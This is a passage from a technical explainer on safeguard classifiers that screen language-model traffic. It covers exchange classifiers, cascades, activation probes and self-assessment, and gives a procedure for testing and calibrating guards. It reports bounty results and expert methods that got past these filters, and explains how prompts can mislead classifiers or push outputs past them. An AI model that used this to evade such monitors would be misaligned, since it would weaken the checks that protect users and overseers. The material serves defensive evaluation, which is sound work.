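The difference between the pair and the exchange classifier could be luck, because testers found only 15 serious vulnerabilities in all. The two systems also guarded different models, and the pair received three times as many attempts. Dividing by the number of attempts corrects for the extra attempts only if testers find vulnerabilities at a steady rate, and they may find the easy ones first.

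Cunningham and colleagues later tested two more systems that read the prompt and response together. The table compares all four. The computation column shows how much computation the filters use relative to the pair.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computation | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
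| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with an activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the pair's rate. If all four systems were equally strong and the discoveries were independent, a result at least this favorable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence than the first comparison alone, where the figure was about 25%. But the two cascades also used newer classifiers and faced some different questions, so the change in what the filters read may not explain the whole improvement.

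The counts also leave out methods that experts found outside the bounty program. These methods defeated the first cascade on most of the forbidden questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate prompt and response classifiers because a larger model read the responses, so we can infer little from the increase about how much compute adding the prompt takes.

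Most of the drop in refusals came before the classifiers read the prompt and response together. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the pair in the table, which still had separate filters, refused only 0.073%, and the final system's rate is 32% lower than that. Thresholds set to refuse less often probably explain part of the earlier drop. The 2025 thresholds allowed the system to refuse up to 5% of the single-message conversations in WildChat, while the 2026 pair refused 0.1% of WildChat.

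### Screening with a cheap classifier first

A single exchange classifier spends as much computation on a recipe for soup as on a question about nerve agents. A cascade avoids most of this cost:

1. A small exchange classifier reads every exchange.
2. If its score stays below a low threshold, no other classifier checks the exchange.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a larger classifier reads the same exchange.
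4. The system blocks the exchange only if the larger classifier flags it too.

Unlike two filters that can each block an exchange, a cascade lets harm through if either stage misses it. With m₁ and m₂ for the miss rates of the two stages and independent errors,

combined miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂).

If the first stage misses 10% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 20%, the cascade misses 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%. The table compares the two arrangements, using false positive rates of 1% and 0.5% for the two classifiers.

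| Errors, if independent | Either classifier can block | Both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| Combined miss rate | 2% | 28% |
| Combined false positive rate | about 1.5% | 0.005% |

The cascade has very few false positives but many more misses. An operator can reduce the misses by lowering the first stage's threshold so that it flags more exchanges. Suppose this cuts the first stage's miss rate to 1% but makes it flag 10% of harmless exchanges. The cascade then misses 20.8% of harmful exchanges, close to the second stage's own 20%. It still refuses at most 0.5% of harmless exchanges, because it refuses only those the second stage also flags, so most of the first stage's false alarms only add computation.

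Overlapping misses are also less of a problem in a cascade than with two filters that can each block. If the larger classifier would also miss everything the smaller one misses, the cascade catches as much harm as the larger one alone.

Cunningham and colleagues followed this approach. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal attack data, which sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second stage. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second. If one check by the small classifier costs 1 unit and one by the large classifier costs 3, then for 10,000 exchanges,

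cascade = 10,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 3 = 13,000 units,

large classifier alone = 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 units.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, which matches the published figure. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little more.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier on its own would have cut compute by a factor of 3, so adding the first stage contributed a further factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 in the simple calculation.

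### Replacing the first stage with a probe

Since the first stage used most of the computation, the researchers replaced it with an activation probe, which uses internal activity that the main model computes anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, the Google model they use as an example, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

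The probe is also an exchange classifier, because the main model's activity at each token of the response depends on the prompt too. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, it let fewer attacks succeed than the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe's scores on these attacks were less closely correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This makes the probe useful beyond the first stage, since it can pick up signs of harm that the larger classifier misses. In a strict cascade, the second stage would overrule it in those cases. The final system instead combines their raw scores:

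final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have passed it. The 28% calculation no longer applies exactly, because the classifier can no longer clear an escalated exchange regardless of the probe's score. The classifier still receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates.

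In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The refusal rate was slightly higher than the first cascade's 0.036%, although the two figures come from different periods and main models. The system's filters used less than one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic says they would add about 1% to the cost of running the model on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

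### The arrangement in use in 2026

Anthropic has extended this design from weapons to cybersecurity. SC Media reported a two-stage system when the company released Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes the same arrangement. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model then decides whether to block, taking the probe's result into account. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests, so a false positive gives the user a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal.

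The first stage for cybersecurity escalates anything it flags as related to the subject. That seems closer to OpenAI's two-stage system for biology, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. Cunningham and colleagues had contrasted their first stage with OpenAI's because theirs looked for attempts to get past the safeguards rather than for a topic. A topic filter sends more harmless traffic to the second stage, but a harmful exchange can't get past it just by appearing well-intentioned.

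The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The filters therefore block a large fraction of low-risk security work and some entirely harmless requests.

A company can greatly reduce such errors without changing the classifier's placement again. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. By comparison, refusals fell by 48% when the exchange classifier replaced the pair of classifiers.

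These filters matter more now that Anthropic offers the same model with different levels of protection. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards.

### Context or independence

Reading the prompt helps a classifier understand the response, but text in the prompt can also mislead it. The harmless passages that She and colleagues added to the prompt could not have changed the output of a filter that read only the response, and such a filter could not have learned the prompt shortcut in HaloGuard 2.0.

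Sharma and colleagues report that their output classifiers performed better than their input classifiers on kinds of attack left out of training, which is another point in favor of output-only filters.

An output-only filter isn't fully independent of the prompt, because the prompt shapes what the main model writes. An attacker who can't mislead the filter directly may still get the model to write in a form the filter doesn't recognize. This is partly why the attacks on the 2025 system worked.

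A filter can be independent by not reading the prompt or by being a separate model from the one that answered. The options differ in both kinds of independence.

| Check | Judges without the prompt | Separate from the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange classifier | No | Yes |
| Activation probe | No | No |
| Self-assessment | No | No |

The last row shows a newer method that has neither kind of independence. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. A short added instruction prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm it was and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

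With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be too high for a blocking filter on ordinary traffic, since it means 100 false alarms in 10,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer, and since June 2026 has used it to find large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both missed.

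O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt which has already persuaded the model to cooperate may also affect the model's self-assessment. O'Shei argues that small separate filters understand less but are isolated from that prompt. An exchange classifier is only partly isolated, because it uses a different model but reads the same prompt. A prompt that works on the main model may fail on the classifier, but an attacker can also write one to mislead both. Anthropic argues that probes have some protection too, because a main model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its final output.

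O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that an exchange classifier could work alongside an output-only filter, but they left out the output-only filter to keep the system simple and did not test the combination. If a company can run only one classifier for weapons information, their results favor one that reads both the prompt and the response. Adding an output-only filter would be most useful against attacks that mislead the exchange classifier but still produce a plainly harmful response.

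An output-only filter would add its own false positives if it could block responses by itself. It could instead send suspicious responses to the second stage of a cascade, where most of its false alarms would only use extra computation. But if that second stage also reads the prompt, the same prompt could cause it to wrongly overrule the alarm. To keep the benefit of independence, the output-only filter must be able to block at least the clearest cases itself.

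## How can a team test that a classifier fits its position?

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it needs to check that each classifier judges the right thing on the text it will receive. The six steps below do this in order, starting with the two that supply the labels and data for all the later tests. No published study has tested the whole procedure, but each step targets a failure that researchers have documented.

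### 1. Write down the label the position needs

An input filter usually needs labels for prompt harm, and an output filter needs labels for response harm. The written definition of harm should also specify how to label difficult cases, such as safe answers to harmful requests, responses that refuse and then comply, and dual-use requests.

AI judges disagree widely when the definition leaves such cases open. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to rate 300 requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The requests were for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Gemma 3 rated 12.7% of them safe, while Llama 3.3 rated 80.9% safe. Much of the gap came from the dual-use category, which Gemma used for 59% of the requests. If a team let dual-use requests pass, between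 71% and 99% of the requests would pass, depending on the judge.

The same judge can also rate a request and its response differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 73% of these requests safe but most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that an AI should not give such advice. Its labels for the requests would be useless for training an output filter.

The wording of an AI judge's instructions can affect its labels. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of the same instructions. The judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version. Results varied most for copyright, by 39.6 points, while those for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points. A team that uses an AI judge should therefore keep its instructions fixed and have people check a sample of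 the labels.

Public benchmarks have wrong labels too. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 benchmark errors for HaloGuard 2.0 and attributed 19.4% of them to wrong labels. That is about 600 items, or 5% of the 12,347 responses in the six benchmarks. The true number could be higher, because the researchers examined only cases where the guard and the label disagreed, or lower, because the guard's own developers decided which labels were wrong. Another 18.1% of the errors came from a difference in policy. These matter too, because a label that correctly applies the benchmark's policy may not fit the team's own definition.

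### 2. Collect data from that position

The best test data consists of the prompts the service's users send and the responses its model writes, in exactly the form the filter will receive. If the application adds documents or instructions to the prompt, the test items need them too.

Responses from another model are a poor substitute for responses from the model the classifier will screen. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested guard models on different models' answers to prompts designed to get past safety training. Llama Guard 2's confidence was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points on answers from Qwen and 39.4 points on answers from Zephyr.

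A random sample of traffic gives the base rate and the false positive rate, but it contains few harmful items. If 1% of responses are harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 harmful ones. If the filter misses 10 of those, its true miss rate could be from about 5% to 18%. A second sample with more harmful items, for example from user reports, narrows this range but overrepresents the kinds of harm that people notice easily.

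#### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team trains two classifiers from the same base model, one on prompts and prompt labels, and the other on prompt-response pairs and response labels. The team tests both classifiers on prompts and on responses, including the prompt with each response. In each test, it sets the threshold to produce a false positive rate of 1%, then measures recall. Unlike F1, recall and false positive rate don't depend directly on the base rate, so the team can compare results between the two positions.

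| | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on prompts | 84% | 41% |
| Trained on responses | 62% | 80% |

Each classifier does well only in its own position, so the team needs both, or one classifier trained on both kinds of text. The next table, also invented, shows results that would point to other problems, with recall on prompts listed first and recall on responses second.

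| Trained on prompts | Trained on responses | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% / 79% | 62% / 80% | The prompt classifier also works on responses | Reuse it if it passes the matched-pair test |
| 84% / 45% | 62% / 47% | Responses are harder to judge, or their labels are unreliable | Check the labels first |
| 84% / 41% | 82% / 43% | The response classifier has learned to judge the prompt | Train it on matched pairs |
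| 52% / 41% | 83% / 80% | The prompt classifier's training data is poor | Improve the data, or use the other classifier for both |

The response test needs many safe answers to harmful prompts, because without them a classifier that ignores the response could still score well. Small differences in recall may also be due to chance. With 200 harmful items, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall between about 74% and 85%, so the team can't conclude that a classifier with a measured recall of 84% is better than one with 80%.

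### 3. Test with and without the other half of the exchange

If an output filter receives both the prompt and the response, the team should test it on the full exchange, on the prompt with an empty response, and on the response alone.

Liu and colleagues ran the second of these tests on three versions of Llama Guard, with 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. An empty response can't be harmful, so the guards should have classified all 200 responses as safe.

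| Guard | Average probability of "safe", safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The guards were judging the prompt although they were instructed to judge the response. Empty responses are rare in practice, so these figures don't predict how often the guards would be wrong on real ones. It is more informative to compare the filter's results on real exchanges with its results when the prompt or the response is removed. If the filter does almost as well without the response, it isn't using the response. If it does almost as well without the prompt, the company could use an output-only filter, which text in the prompt can't mislead directly.

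An input filter has to judge a prompt before the model responds. In a test, the team can still let its model answer the prompts and count the harmful answers to those the filter passed. Only an output filter could catch those answers.

### 4. Test on matched pairs

A team can test a classifier with matched pairs, which change one half of an exchange and keep the other, because an exchange with one half missing is an unnatural input. When the prompt stays the same and the response changes from safe to harmful, the verdict should change. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 got only 13.9% of pairs right on this test. The reverse test pairs the same safe response first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and the verdict should stay the same.

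*Safety Reconstructed* includes the reverse test for eight guards, using 250 pairs. One of them is the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the words of a response fit the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The table shows how many more of the safe responses each guard flagged when the prompt was unsafe.

| Guard | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
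| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

The prompt shortcut is therefore not unique to HaloGuard, and a guard can rely too much on the prompt even when it also uses the response. WildGuard became much more accurate when Mishra and colleagues gave it the response, but the prompt still influenced many of its verdicts here.

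The paper attributes the low numbers for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard to their separate instructions for prompts and responses. But a guard that rarely flags responses would also score near zero. On two response benchmarks in the same paper, two of the three ShieldGemma sizes had F1 scores below 29 out of 100, so ShieldGemma's zero may only reflect how rarely it flags responses. NemoGuard scored 92 and 77 on those benchmarks, so its result is more convincing. A team needs both kinds of pairs to tell these cases apart.

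For an input filter, each pair should consist of two similarly worded prompts, only one of them harmful. A team could pair a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person.

### 5. Reset the threshold at the real base rate

A threshold chosen on a benchmark rarely suits a live service, where harm is usually much less common. To choose a new one, the team needs to know the base rate from its random sample and what the scores mean.

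#### Does a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of harm?

It does if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 items with that score are harmful. Researchers usually measure something slightly different, the expected calibration error, which is based on confidence in the verdict. A score of 0.1 for "unsafe" counts as 90% confidence in "safe". They group the verdicts by confidence and calculate

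calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts × |accuracy − average confidence|).

Suppose half of the verdicts average 95% confidence but are right 80% of the time, and the other half average 65% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured this error for nine guards and found they tended to be overconfident. The average errors ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 points on prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 on responses. The table shows the six guards that judge both. WildGuardTest is useful here because it labels both the prompt and the response in the same exchanges.

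| Guard | Prompts, average | Responses, average | WildGuardTest prompts | WildGuardTest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 14.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 26.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 11.1 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 | 8.0 | 29.3 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 15.9 |

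On average, four of the six guards were worse calibrated on responses than on prompts, but on WildGuardTest four of the six were worse on prompts. Neither position is reliably better calibrated, so a team has to measure both.

Newer results are just as mixed. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the largest Qwen3Guard had an average error of 15.6 points on three prompt benchmarks and 8.9 on three response benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 had an average error of 7.5 on prompts and 12.2 on responses. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest error overall, with 8.4 on prompts and 7.0 on responses.

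#### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's two raw numbers by a constant T before turning them into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(u/T) / (exp(u/T) + exp(s/T)).

With u = 1.2 and s = −0.8, the score is 0.88 when the temperature T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 2. A higher temperature moves every score toward 0.5 but never past it, so it doesn't change the ranking of the items or the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

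*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on six general-purpose models acting as moderators. Choosing T on half of the data cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains for guards when they chose T on one set of prompts and used it on all the other data sets. For Llama Guard 3, the error stayed at 16.1 on prompts and fell from 24.0 to 22.0 on responses. Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which measures how the guard scores an empty input and corrects for that bias. It lowered Llama Guard 3's error on prompts to 15.4 but raised its error on responses to 30.6, so a correction that helps in one position can do harm in the other.

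Calibration is even worse on unfamiliar formats. Every open guard that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 30 points on agent logs or on at least one benchmark of written policies. Temperature scaling cut the average error of their own guard on these tests from 30 points to 18, while their training penalty for misplaced confidence cut it to 8. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training guards for semantic robustness also improved calibration, about as much as temperature scaling did.

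Good calibration doesn't make a classifier accurate. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo 2 had the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of the harmful items.

#### From scores to a threshold

Suppose a miss costs λ times as much as a false positive. If the scores are calibrated for the service's own traffic, blocking an item is worthwhile when its chance of harm is above

1 / (1 + λ).

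If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs ten times as much, it is about 0.09.

The costs and the base rate also affect which classifier is best. With b for the base rate, Hu calculates the average cost per item as

cost = (1 − b) × false positive rate + b × λ × miss rate.

OLMo 2 had a false positive rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, while the larger Qwen2.5 had 18.6% and 8.7%. If 5% of items are harmful and both kinds of error count equally, OLMo 2 does better, with an average error of 0.12 per item against 0.18 for Qwen2.5. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive, Qwen2.5 does better, with a weighted error of 0.22 per item against 0.36 for OLMo 2.

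The team should then measure recall at the threshold it has chosen. Akinrele and Gowda warn that a detector can rank harmful prompts well on average and still score many of them below the strict threshold a service needs to avoid false positives.

A team should also be wary of benchmark scores computed with a different threshold for each data set. Lenin and colleagues found that this inflated average F1 by about three points. They used one rule for all six data sets because, in deployment, there is no way to know which data set a message resembles.

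### 6. Run the filter without letting it block

In the last step, the filter scores live traffic while the main model answers as usual. The record-only settings on Bedrock and Azure allow this. Human reviewers can then check what the filter flagged. Any existing protection against severe harm should stay on during this step.

Reviewers also have to check some unflagged exchanges to find harmful ones the filter missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter flags 120 of 10,000 exchanges and that 80 of these are harmful. The reviewers also check 1,000 of the 9,880 unflagged exchanges and find one harmful one. This suggests about 10 misses overall and a recall of 89%. But the estimate of misses rests on a single case, and the true recall could be as low as about 60%. Reviewing more exchanges with scores just below the threshold would help find misses, but the team would have to account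 for the uneven sampling when estimating recall.

#### Counting the filter's own refusals

A trial without blocking also separates the filter's contribution from the main model's. In tests with blocking, Zhang and colleagues separated the two by searching for the fixed message that the filter sends when it blocks a request. The model never answers a blocked request, so no request counts twice:

filter's share = filter's blocks / (filter's blocks + model's refusals).

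They calculated this for WildGuard in front of two models, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

| Text that WildGuard received | Blocks | Model's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral message, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

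With 28 blocks and 34 refusals, for example, the share is 28 / 62, or 45%.

The 99% setting can't occur in a real service. The researchers gave WildGuard the original wording of each request and gave the model the disguised version, but a deployed filter receives only the disguised version that the attacker sends.

Developers can create this setting by accident. Zhang and colleagues found test software that stores only one version of each prompt, so it can't distinguish the benchmark's original request from the text an attacker would send. Another defense seemed to cut successful attacks by 63 percentage points in one test, but by only 3 when it received the text an attacker would send.

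A team that counts only total refusals can miss the opposite problem, a filter that does nothing. In one test with 100 requests in images, a text-only filter blocked none of them, but 91 still ended in a refusal. With another filter, which blocked 99, all 100 ended in a refusal.

A trial without blocking can measure how much harm the filter prevents, which the filter's share doesn't. In the trial, the model also responds to requests that the filter would have blocked, so the team can count how many harmful responses the filter would have stopped and how many safe ones users would have lost.
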